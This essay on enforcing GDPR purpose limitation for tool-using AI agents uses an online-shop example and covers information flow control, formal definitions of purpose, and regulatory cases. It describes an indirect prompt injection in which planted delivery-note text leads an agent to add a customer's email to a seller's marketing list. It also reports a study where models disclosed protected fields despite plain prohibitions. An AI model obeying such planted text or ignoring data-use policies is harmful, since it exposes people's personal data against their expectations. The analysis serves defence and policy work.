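# Enforcing purpose restrictions on tool-using AI agents through information flow control

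## AI agents, their tools and the data they handle

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It can, for example, search a mailbox, query a database and send what it finds to somebody. Much of the data it handles is about people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule known as purpose limitation. Research on making agents follow this rule draws heavily on information flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks data after a program has read it and limits where the data, and anything derived from it, may go.

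An imaginary online shop uses one AI agent for customer service, marketing and everything else that involves writing to customers. The agent can look up orders, query the courier's tracking service and send email, including marketing email. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived, and gives her email address and order number so that the shop can look into it. Organisations already deploy agents in customer service and e-commerce, according to *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

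### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would work in much the same way. First the harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, a description of every available tool, and the customer's message. The model then generates either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as looking up a specific order number. The harness, not the model, executes the call, appends the result to the prompt, and gives the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. If the order record shows that the parcel left the warehouse on Monday, the model might next request a call to the tracking service, and then an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model produces a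 message without a tool call.

A model's context window is the text it receives when generating its next step, and every model has a limit on how long this text can be. In Codex, each new prompt in the loop begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when the user writes again, the prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter version, which in an early version of Codex was a summary that the model wrote. The customer's email address from the first message may therefore still be in the window at the twentieth step, along with whatever the agent has read since.

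*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains that a language model has no memory of its own between sessions. Developers add a store, such as a set of files or a database, which the agent writes to and later reads from. Short-term memory lasts for one run, while long-term memory carries over and may hold facts about a user, records of past events, or rules for doing a task. System logs are a further store that is easy to overlook. Memory layouts range from a single repository, from which the agent selects what to use, to separate compartments for each activity, case and user. With a single repository, what a customer wrote in March to trace a missing parcel is available in June for any task. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points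 out that stored data can even resurface for a different user.

Many tools belong to someone other than the agent's operator. Agents commonly connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) traces the standard to the AI company Anthropic in 2024. In a release post of 28 July, MCP's maintainers put downloads of their main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP specification requires applications to get a user's explicit consent before they expose the user's data to a server, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

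### Permission to read and permission to use

Access control determines whether a program may open a record. The shop's agent must have access to the email address, because it cannot reply without it. But access control does not restrict what the agent then does with the address. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, where an agent may see a user's occupation to route a support request, but the policy forbids sending it to a marketing service. Ordinary tool permissions cannot express this rule because they control whether the agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put in each argument or for what purpose.

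The gap also exists in conventional software, but there a programmer can close it by hand. The code that handles a complaint passes the address only to the reply function, a reviewer can read the code to confirm this, and the code will do the same thing each time it runs. With an agent, the route is not fixed in advance. Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are designed to be "model-controlled", according to the protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, so the model determines where the address goes during the run. The AEPD warns that where the operator has weak control over an agent's environment, even a delayed reply from an outside service can cause the next run to take a different path.

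The model produces a single stream of output from everything in its context window. Any sentence in an email it writes may be influenced by the complaint, the order record, a courier's web page or a note from last spring, and a reader cannot reliably tell which from the text alone. An exact copy of an address is easy to spot, but a paraphrase is harder to trace to its source, as is a decision to write to one customer and not another.

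Inspecting only the agent's final answer to the user is not enough either, because data also leaves through database queries, tool arguments, memory writes and messages to other agents, as Lahjouji and Colaco stress. Such inspection worked tolerably for chatbots, which could reveal private data only in their answers. *ArguShield* (2026) adds that the receiving tool may have the private values before any final response exists. One request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026), and each tool's operator has its own data policies. The AEPD treats calls to internet services as outputs to the outside world, which both the user and the organisation responsible may not notice.

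None of this changes the legal standard. The AEPD compares an agent that books business travel with an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job, and holds that the analysis of purpose is the same for all three. The difficulty is getting the agent to comply. A shop can tell a human assistant what the addresses are for, and it can write the same policy into an agent's prompt, but the model may not follow it.

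### One email address, three uses

When all goes well, the agent looks up the order, learns from the courier that the parcel is in a depot, and writes to the customer at the address she gave. The agent uses the address in only one argument of one tool call, for the purpose she gave it.

Suppose instead that a seller on the shop's marketplace wants more names on its promotional list. The seller plants text in its delivery notes, which the agent reads when it handles a late parcel, that presents joining the list as part of the procedure. If the model treats this text as an instruction, it calls the marketing tool with the customer's address. It then answers her question about the parcel correctly, so she sees nothing wrong. Every permission check also passes, because the agent is allowed to read the address and use the marketing tool.

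This is prompt injection, in which a model takes text planted in data as an instruction. It is the "indirect" kind because the attacker never addresses the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why the flaw is so hard to fix. Databases had a similar flaw, in which text from a web form could run as a command, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such division to enforce. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the tokens before it, and the shop's instructions and the seller's notes are both just tokens. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this and wants designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something with real authority that an outsider may always be able to mislead.

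It is less clear how often prompt injection happens outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so few clear cases reach the public record. That may well be right, but it is hard to test, because a minor threat would also produce few recorded incidents.

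Dong and colleagues tested a situation close to the shop's. They gave models an invented customer profile (age, gender, income bracket, occupation) and asked for a tool call to prepare a product offer. The prompt contained a policy on which fields the model could use and a memo claiming, with varying insistence, that the offer needed the protected ones. They ran 120 sessions, covering every combination of six levels of pressure, four policy strengths and five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. In 60 sessions the model copied protected values into the call, with rates for individual models ranging from 20.8% to 75.0%. Firmer policy wording reduced disclosure from 66.7% of sessions at the weakest setting to 26.7% at the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the three Claude configurations still disclosed protected data in 8 of 18 sessions, while the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed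 none.

Each combination was tested in only one session, so the ranking of the models means little. No data was actually sent, because the researchers only captured the calls that the models proposed. Still, a plainly worded prohibition failed in 8 of 30 sessions, so a shop cannot rely on the prompt to enforce its policy.

The remaining kind of misuse involves no attacker and no hidden text. A week after the parcel turns up, an employee makes a normal request, asking the agent to send a discount code to customers who might stop buying from the shop. The agent searches its memory, finds a note about a late parcel and an annoyed customer, with her email address attached, and writes to her. She gave her address so that the shop could find a parcel, but the agent has used it for advertising. Whether the law forbids this email depends on what the shop told her and what she agreed to, and no step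 in the agent's loop checked either.

The shop's discount email has little to do with secrecy, because it goes to the customer herself. Secrecy does matter in an office example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which also needs no attacker. A user asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One colleague has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and another, who is not yet allowed to see them, has also written. After reading both messages, the agent might include the figures in its reply to the second colleague. A rule about who may read the figures would prevent that, but the same sort of rule would allow the discount email, since the customer may see her own address. Lahjouji and Colaco have a category for such cases, policy and consent violations, in which the use is wrong even though nothing has leaked in the technical sense.

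The memory note that made the misuse possible held more than any later task needed. *Purpose IR* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether there is a meeting reminder. To answer yes or no, the agent may have to read a notification containing the sender's name, an office location, a phone number and the full message. Those details can remain in plans, summaries and memories, where later steps read them.

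Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says this kind of problem is more likely when purposes are defined so broadly that they cover an open-ended agent, or when the agent is connected to databases that its task does not need. A shop that declares its purpose as "customer relations" makes the first mistake, because that arguably covers both the parcel enquiry and the discount code. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, a practitioner's analysis by Webber, proposes explicit rules instead, such as limiting an agent to the contact details and recent transactions that relate to a support request. Such rules depend on a purpose that somebody has declared in advance in a privacy notice, a policy file or a user's request.

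Using separate agents for separate purposes also helps. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* warns of "purpose drift" where one agent serves several activities. The shop should probably run one agent for support and another for marketing, each with its own memory. But a support agent that can send email can still include a discount offer in its reply about the parcel, even though it is using the right tool and writing to the right person.

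### Enforcement outside the model

OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that the boundary around the model's instructions will fail at some point, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go. The advice also applies when there is no attacker. Microsoft's similar rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or a prompt injection. Lahjouji and Colaco matched the available defences to the ways agents expose data, and they recommend information flow control to a builder who has room for only one advanced mechanism, though they base this judgement on the literature and not on a test.

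Three kinds of technique enforce the restriction in software that does not rely on the model's good behaviour. Taint tracking labels data, passes the labels on to everything computed from it, and checks them before each tool call. Capabilities are unforgeable grants of authority to perform particular actions on a particular object. An agent handling a late parcel, for example, could hold a grant to write to that customer but none to use the marketing tool. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives a short-lived certificate from each request, but cautions that this does not prove that later uses of the returned data fit a purpose. Usage control sets conditions on what may happen after access and takes earlier events into account. For example, it could forbid sending marketing email to an address that the agent learned in a support conversation unless the customer has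 since agreed to it.

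## What it means to use data for a purpose

All of these techniques need a purpose to check against, and purposes are hard to specify. European law defines them in words that people have to interpret. Computer scientists have tried to define them precisely enough for software to test whether an action served a given purpose.

### Purpose limitation in law

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The directive that the GDPR replaced had nearly the same wording, which *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains term by term. The opinion came from the Article 29 Working Party, an independent EU advisory body on data protection.

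A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which uses fall within it. The Working Party thought that "marketing purposes" or "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague without more detail. A purpose is explicit if the organisation has expressed it, by the time it collects the data, clearly enough that staff, regulators and customers would all understand it the same way. It is legitimate if it complies with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law. If the shop says it uses addresses given to customer support to resolve the enquiry, that purpose probably meets all three conditions, but "customer relations" probably doesn't. A misleading notice doesn't protect the shop, because when the stated purpose doesn't match reality, the Working Party looks to the facts and to what people could reasonably expect.

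The rule doesn't ban every new use. It bans incompatible ones, and the Working Party took the double negative to be a deliberate way of leaving some flexibility. Article 6(4) applies when an organisation wants to use data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a specific law that allows it. The organisation must then consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
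- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a sensitive category such as health;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The discount email is only weakly linked to the customer's request, since tracing a parcel and winning back a customer have little in common except that the shop does both. She gave her address while asking for help and probably expected only a reply. On the other hand, an email address is not sensitive, one unwanted email does little harm, and the shop could include an easy way to opt out. Adding her address to the seller's promotional list is much harder to justify, because another business gets it for its own benefit and nobody told her that this might happen.

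The Working Party discussed a similar case, in which an online shop delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. Using the customer's address for the delivery needs no analysis. If the shop wants to send her vouchers for its dairy products, or pass her details to a butcher who has opened nearby, it cannot assume that either use is compatible with the original purpose, and one may be compatible even if the other is not. In the opinion's example of an obviously incompatible use, a shop secretly detects what kind of computer its customers have and gives bigger discounts to Windows users.

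The GDPR does not weight the factors, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the discount email. Leaving that judgement to an agent at every tool call would be unwise, so somebody at the shop has to make it beforehand and write down the result as a rule. They also have to check the ePrivacy Directive, which has its own provisions on unsolicited messages.

Under Article 5(1)(b), using data for a new purpose doesn't count as incompatible if the purpose is archiving in the public interest, research or statistics and the organisation applies suitable safeguards. In 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed wording to make clear that scientific research needs no further compatibility test. In October, member states agreed their position on the wider package of changes, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on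 Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come.

### Consent, necessity, intent and access

Purpose is distinct from consent, though people often confuse the two. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing in Article 6(1), alongside others such as performing a contract. An organisation needs both a ground and a purpose, and consent only counts if the person gives it for specific purposes. The shop doesn't need the customer's consent to trace her parcel, because it is carrying out its contract with her, but it still has to specify what the address is for. If she agrees to the shop's request to send her discounts, it doesn't have to apply the compatibility test.

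Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so nobody can apply it until the purpose is fixed. An agent can break this rule without breaking purpose limitation, and vice versa. If it sends the courier the customer's entire order history along with the tracking number, the purpose is right but the data is excessive. The discount email uses only the one address it needs, but for the wrong purpose. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its 2026 report on agents, adds that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in future.

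A user's intent is also different from a purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* separates what the user asked for, how the software interpreted it, and how much of that interpretation existing policy permits. All three start with the person giving the instruction, whereas a purpose comes with the data, which is often about somebody else. When the employee asks the agent to send discount codes, the agent may understand and follow the request exactly and still use the customer's address for something she never heard about. Access permission is even less specific, since an agent allowed to open the address may do so for any reason.

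### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a rival account of what goes wrong in such cases, which she called contextual integrity. She describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or under a legal duty. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social setting. When a patient describes an illness to a doctor in confidence, the flow fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor passes the same facts to the patient's employer, that flow violates those norms, even if the clinic's privacy notice allows it.

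The account's main attraction is its independence from the notice, since a company cannot make a flow appropriate by declaring a broad enough purpose. It also handles the seller's promotional list easily, because the recipient has changed. The discount email is harder, because if the whole shop counts as one recipient, the address hasn't gone anywhere new. An analyst could treat marketing and support as separate recipients, or say that the customer gave her address on the condition that the shop used it only to trace the parcel. But this condition is just a purpose written as a transmission principle.

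Contextual integrity seems best suited to data that changes hands, while purpose limitation also covers a change of use within one organisation. The two overlap in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which lists the context of collection among the factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. The Article 29 Working Party interprets that factor as what a reasonable person in the data subject's position would expect the data to be used for.

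### Purpose as a plan

Neither account gives auditors a method for inferring a person's purpose from a record of their actions. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) offered the first formal definition in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. An action is for a purpose if somebody chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

Their main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray and sends it for a specialised test to a private practice that the doctor owns. American health privacy law allows this if it is for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects that the doctor sent it for profit.

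Tschantz and colleagues judge whether an action was for a purpose by asking whether it was redundant. If the auditor removes the action from the sequence, leaves everything else unchanged, and the sequence still reaches the goal, the action was redundant and was not for that purpose. Requiring the action to be necessary would be too strict. If a doctor had to consult one of two equally good specialists, neither referral was necessary, but whichever one the doctor made was still for treatment. Requiring success would also be too strict, because a medical test done for treatment can fail.

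To handle chance and degrees of success, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability $t$ of reaching each state after each action, and a reward. For a purpose $p$, the reward $r^p(q,a)$ is a number for how much action $a$ advances the purpose in state $q$. A strategy $\sigma$ picks one action for each state, and its expected value from state $q$ is

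$$V(\sigma,q)=r^p(q,\sigma(q))+\gamma\sum_{q'}t(q'\mid q,\sigma(q))\,V(\sigma,q')$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Somebody who planned only for $p$ would follow a strategy with the highest possible value.

In the hospital model, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to the practice, whose test works 80% of the time. If the X-ray is enough and the doctor sends it anyway, the diagnosis comes one step later, and its value at the outset drops from $12\gamma$ to $12\gamma^2$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, for example, the value drops from 10.8 to 9.7, so no optimal plan for treatment includes this unnecessary referral.

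Discounting doesn't penalize a pointless action that comes after the last reward, because the action delays no reward. A doctor who makes the diagnosis and then sends off the record scores as well as one who stops after the diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore modify the model by adding an irrevocable option to do nothing, which earns zero. They also discard an optimal strategy if another optimal strategy uses only some of its actions. Suppose the shop's agent answers the question about the parcel and then adds the customer to the seller's list. This could count as optimal support work under an ordinary Markov decision process, but the extra call is redundant under the modified one, so it was not for support.

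The auditor then compares the log with everything that an optimal, non-redundant plan for treatment could have produced. If nothing matches, the doctor broke the rule that records are only for treatment. The AUDIT algorithm does this without listing every possibility. It first checks whether any logged action had an expected value of zero or less, in which case doing nothing would have been at least as good. It then solves the model twice, once unchanged and once with a penalty on every alternative large enough to force the solution to follow the log. If following the log lowers the best attainable value, no optimal plan could have produced the log.

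AUDIT flags the doctor who sent a clear X-ray but not the one who sent an unclear X-ray. The absence of a flag doesn't prove that the second doctor's motive was treatment, because a doctor who only wanted the fee would have sent the unclear X-ray too. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability", and they consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that requires a purpose. Under a rule that forbids a purpose, such as "not for profit", the auditor knows that the doctor complied if the log fits no plan for profit, but cannot tell if the log does fit one.

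The definition also assumes that people plan perfectly. An honest but clumsy doctor may appear to violate an "only for treatment" rule, while someone who pursues profit half-heartedly may escape a "not for profit" rule. An AI agent that takes a few unnecessary steps would cause the same false alarms as the doctor. Someone also has to build the model, with its states, probabilities and rewards, which looks feasible for late parcels but much less so for a general assistant. Even a good model of one run could miss a purpose that emerges only over several runs.

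### Purposes as bare names

Many systems treat a purpose as a name. A policy file might attach "support" to the customer's address and "marketing" to the promotional tool, so that the software only has to check whether the two names match. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, object that this lets the organisation interpret the name as it likes. If a company collects email addresses for "communication", it can use them for both billing and marketing, although most users would strongly prefer that it use them only for billing.

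Tschantz and colleagues point out that the earlier systems they reviewed all rely on someone having already decided which actions serve which purpose. Byun and colleagues attached purposes to data and to staff roles, and their software grants access when the two match, but staff who have access can still use the data for something else. Hayati and Abadi attached purposes to a program's inputs and to sections of its code, so that the program won't compile if data for one purpose can reach code for another. This is an improvement because it follows the data, but it ignores context, so a given piece of code is either always or never allowed to use the data, regardless of what happened earlier.

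De Masellis and colleagues define a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with constraints on their order. In their example, a job-hunting company interviews a student, who then decides whether to release academic transcripts. The company may not fetch the transcripts until the student agrees. They write such constraints in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Before each task, a monitor checks that the employee may perform it and that the available staff can still complete the workflow. The second check is NP-hard once two tasks must go to different people, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

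A workflow suits a job agency better than it suits an AI agent, because the order of an agent's tool calls depends on what the model does during the run. If the shop had to write out every acceptable order, it would lose much of the reason for using an agent. Purpose names are crude and depend on people attaching them correctly, but software can easily check them whatever order the agent follows.

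### Hard cases

Suppose the agent tells the customer where her parcel is and adds a discount code in the same email. The Article 29 Working Party would apply the rules to each purpose, so the shop would have to justify the code separately. Tracing the parcel doesn't require the code, but the shop might call it an apology, which is arguably part of customer support. An auditor could then ask whether the shop would have sent the code if it had no interest in selling her anything else.

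Asking whether someone would have done the same thing without a given purpose can give strange answers. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he only has time for both if he flies. Without the lecture he would not have flown to New York, so the New York flight seems to have been partly for the lecture, and the conference should perhaps help pay for it. That can't be right, but they leave the problem open.

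A purpose as broad as "improving services" is hard to enforce through auditing. Almost anything the shop does with data might improve some service a little, so almost any log would fit a plan for that purpose, and AUDIT would rarely find a violation. The law deals with this before any audit, by rejecting the purpose as too vague. The Working Party does accept an overall purpose that covers several related operations, as long as the organisation doesn't use it to justify operations only remotely related to the original purpose.

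An instruction such as "keep our customers happy" gives an agent an equally broad goal. The ICO warns that future agents pursuing a goal set by a human may seek out new personal data or reuse data that an organisation collected for another purpose. It recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* handles compound requests similarly. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she approves, the agent at first has authority only to search and show her the results. It gets authority to delete once she has picked a record. An organisation could likewise split "keep our customers happy" into parts and state a purpose for each. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes a written policy for each agent that covers its purpose, authority and memory, but leaves regulatory compliance as a separate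 concern.

### Whether agents and purpose limitation are mismatched

Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argue that agents undermine a basic assumption of purpose limitation, which is that an organisation can say in advance what it will use data for. Agents, they write, can revise their own goals and adapt continuously with little human oversight. They conclude that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" because nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand.

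*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the ICO for worrying that agents' purposes may be too wide. It argues that an agent cannot broaden its own purpose, because its system prompt (its standing instructions) and its tools strictly limit it. If an agent reads more personal data than necessary, the paper argues, a developer failed to restrict its access. The paper is right to hold developers responsible, but it exaggerates how well a prompt and a list of tools can restrict an agent. The discount email required only data and tools that the shop had meant its agent to have. Dong and colleagues also found that a model may disregard even a plainly worded prohibition in its prompt.

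The ICO holds that agents will not have intent within the next two to five years, and that organisations remain responsible for what they do with personal data. It admits that as agents gain autonomy, it becomes harder to specify fully what a user wants. But an organisation that cannot fully control an agent can still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, finding that it already addresses the risks of agents in principle. In 2013, the Working Party faced a version of the argument about big data, and called it a dangerous pitfall to weaken a valid concept because a changed reality had made it harder to apply.

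The mismatch argument seems to rest on confusing an agent's goal with the steps it takes to reach it. The planning definition fixes what the plan is meant to achieve and leaves the steps open, so it doesn't require predicting every tool call, which nobody can do. The argument is much stronger for an agent that revises its goals, because an auditor would have no fixed purpose to test its actions against. The ICO's reply still applies, because a shop doesn't have to give such an agent personal data.

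Even when the goal is fixed, inferring a purpose from actions is hard. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that organisations might use purposes mainly as a guide for writing simpler rules. They say many hospitals would forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion. Nobody then has to establish the doctor's motive. The shop's equivalent would be the usage-control rule against marketing to addresses from support conversations. Software could check that rule, though it would block a few harmless messages.

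## How regulators have enforced purpose limitation

In most published cases, regulators compared what an organisation had told people about their data with what it then did, or showed that it lacked consent. They rarely had to infer its purpose from a record of its actions. The problem was often that the organisation had reused data for a new purpose, but regulators based few of the decisions on purpose limitation alone.

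### Twitter's security phone numbers

The best-documented American case resembles the shop's discount email but involved millions of people. In May 2022 the US government sued Twitter, now called X, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure. About 2 million users gave a number to turn on two-factor authentication, which sends a code to the user's phone at login. About 37 million gave a number or an email address so they could recover their account if they lost the password. Another 104 million gave one because Twitter suspected a problem with their account and required contact details before restoring full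 access.

Twitter also used these details to sell advertising. An advertiser could supply a list of phone numbers or email addresses, either its own or a data broker's, and Twitter would match the list against its users' details to decide who saw the advertisement. Advertising brought in $2.99 billion of the company's $3.4 billion revenue in 2019.

The Justice Department relied mainly on Twitter's own screens. It reproduced the prompts that asked for a phone number, followed their links, and found that neither the prompts nor the linked pages mentioned advertising until September 2019. It also had to show that the omission mattered to users, so it cited the hostile reaction when Twitter disclosed in October 2019 that it had used the numbers for advertising. Because of that disclosure, nobody had to deduce from server logs how Twitter was using them.

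The main legal ground against Twitter was deception, which the FTC Act prohibits. Twitter was also exposed to a civil penalty for breaching a 2011 FTC order that forbade it to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. A purpose limitation rule appears only in a further allegation about the Privacy Shield, a framework under which American companies could receive personal data from the EU and Switzerland. Companies that joined promised not to process data in a way "incompatible with the purposes for which it has been collected". The US Department of Justice accused Twitter of falsely claiming to comply, so this allegation was also about a false statement.

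The Twitter case is a limited example of enforcing purpose limitation. Most of the deception claim would have disappeared if Twitter had said clearly in the prompts that it would also use the phone numbers for advertising. Under the GDPR, Twitter would still have needed a legal ground for the advertising.

Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and gave up its right to appeal. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022), it had to pay $150 million, a little over a dollar for each affected user. It also had to:

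- stop using phone numbers and email addresses for advertising if users had given them for account security before the order took effect;
- tell users who had joined before mid-September 2019 that it might have used their details in this way;
- offer a secure login method that needs no phone number;
- run a privacy programme, with a written review before it launches any product that poses a material risk to personal data.

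The FTC adds limits on employees' access to users' data.

The advertising ban restricts the purposes for which Twitter may use particular data, but it's narrow. It doesn't cover details that users gave after the order took effect. For those, the main restraint seems to be the order's general ban on misrepresentation, so Twitter could perhaps use them for advertising if it said so plainly. The advertising ban also allows Twitter to use a phone number that it obtained separately from the security feature. If a user types the same number into a security prompt and, months later, into a form for special offers, Twitter may use the second entry for advertising but not the first. A database that stores only the number can't distinguish the two entries, so Twitter has to record where each copy came from, using a method that the court left it to choose.

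X has since tried twice to get rid of the order. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu* reports that X first asked the federal court to modify or end it, complaining that the FTC's investigation of its compliance had become biased. The judge refused, essentially because he thought he had no authority over an order that the FTC had issued. On 15 May 2026, X asked the FTC to set the order aside immediately or, failing that, to end it by the close of 2026. According to the FTC's summary (2026), X argued that the order binds a company that no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the failures has left, and that compliance costs millions of dollars for no valid regulatory purpose. X also invoked the federal government's AI Action Plan.

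In *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, Budington (2026) replied for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a company shouldn't escape its privacy obligations by changing its name. Senator Markey's office (2026) made the same objection in a letter on 22 July, when the petition was still open. The order has survived one court challenge, though the judge didn't have to decide whether its terms were justified.

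### Voice recordings, driving data and health articles

Other American cases involve data that a company collected for one purpose and used for another. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon had collected the recordings to answer spoken requests, and it also used them to improve Alexa.

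The case against Amazon rested on deception and a federal rule on children's online privacy. Under that rule, a company may keep a child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected the data. This limits how long data is kept, though, and the case was mostly about retention and deletion. Amazon paid $25 million to settle. It also agreed not to create or improve products using recordings that customers had asked it to delete. An engineer could enforce this by checking recordings before they enter a training system, provided the deletion request stays linked to every copy and transcript of the recording.

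The FTC's case against General Motors was about whether drivers had consented to the sale of their data. Drivers signed up for a feature called Smart Driver, which the company presented as a way to learn about their own driving habits. General Motors collected their precise location, in some cases every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding. It sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process was misleading and that drivers had never properly agreed to the sale. Its final order, from January 2026, bans General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires drivers' express consent for most collection and use. The company, which unlike Twitter had no earlier order to breach, paid no fine.

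California's July 2025 settlement with the health website Healthline comes closer to enforcing purpose limitation itself. Healthline shared readers' data with advertising companies, including the titles of articles that suggested a reader had just received a particular diagnosis. California's privacy law requires businesses to use data in ways that fit the purpose for which they collected it, or another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's attorney general alleged that Healthline broke this rule because people reading about an illness wouldn't expect the site to tell advertisers what they read.

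The attorney general also alleged that Healthline's opt-out didn't work and that its contracts with advertising companies lacked the required privacy terms. Either allegation could have supported a case without the purpose rule. Healthline paid $1.55 million and agreed to stop sharing article titles that reveal a likely diagnosis. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on how far the purpose rule extends.

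In this case, the investigators tested the opt-out themselves as well as reading the privacy notice, and observed that the site kept sending data to advertisers. Of the American cases, this one came closest to checking a data flow directly. The investigators could do this because the data was sent from their own web browser, where anyone with the right tools can observe it. But an AI agent's tool calls usually run on the operator's servers, where a customer or regulator can't see them without the operator's help.

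### European cases that rest on the purpose rule

In Europe, regulators can enforce purpose limitation directly, without first finding a false promise. In 2018, for example, two residents of a Belgian municipality were in contact with their mayor by email, through their architect, about a planning matter. The day before the local elections, the mayor replied with a campaign message. In May 2019 Belgium's data protection authority fined him €2,000, finding that he had obtained the addresses for municipal business and that campaigning was incompatible with that purpose.

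This case closely resembles the discount email. People gave an address to get something done, and the recipient then used it to promote himself to them. The mayor was entitled to have the addresses, and they stayed with him. The authority didn't need to establish his motives, because the planning correspondence and his later email proved the two uses. It held him to a higher standard as a public official, so a shop might get more leeway. A shop writing to its own customers might also be able to rely on special marketing rules that didn't cover a campaigning mayor.

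The leading court ruling is more permissive. It concerns Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, which copied many customers' data into a test database while fixing a server fault in 2018 and then forgot to delete the copy. About a year and a half later, an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company, which reported the breach. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints for breaking the rules on both purpose and storage.

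Digi challenged the fine, and the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR. In October 2022, in case C-77/21, the Court held that purpose limitation doesn't prevent a company from copying customer data into a database for testing and fixing errors, provided this is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility requires a concrete and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and the new use must not stray from what customers can legitimately expect. The Court thought that correcting errors was sufficiently linked to supplying the service, since the errors could harm the service customers were paying for, but it left the final assessment to the Budapest court. It also held that the storage limitation rule forbids keeping the database after the tests are over.

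The ruling suggests that a copy in an AI agent's log or memory store isn't unlawful merely because it is a copy. A shop could probably keep the details of a failed courier lookup long enough to find the fault, but it couldn't leave them there for the marketing team to find a year later. An expiry date on the data is therefore as important as the name of the purpose.

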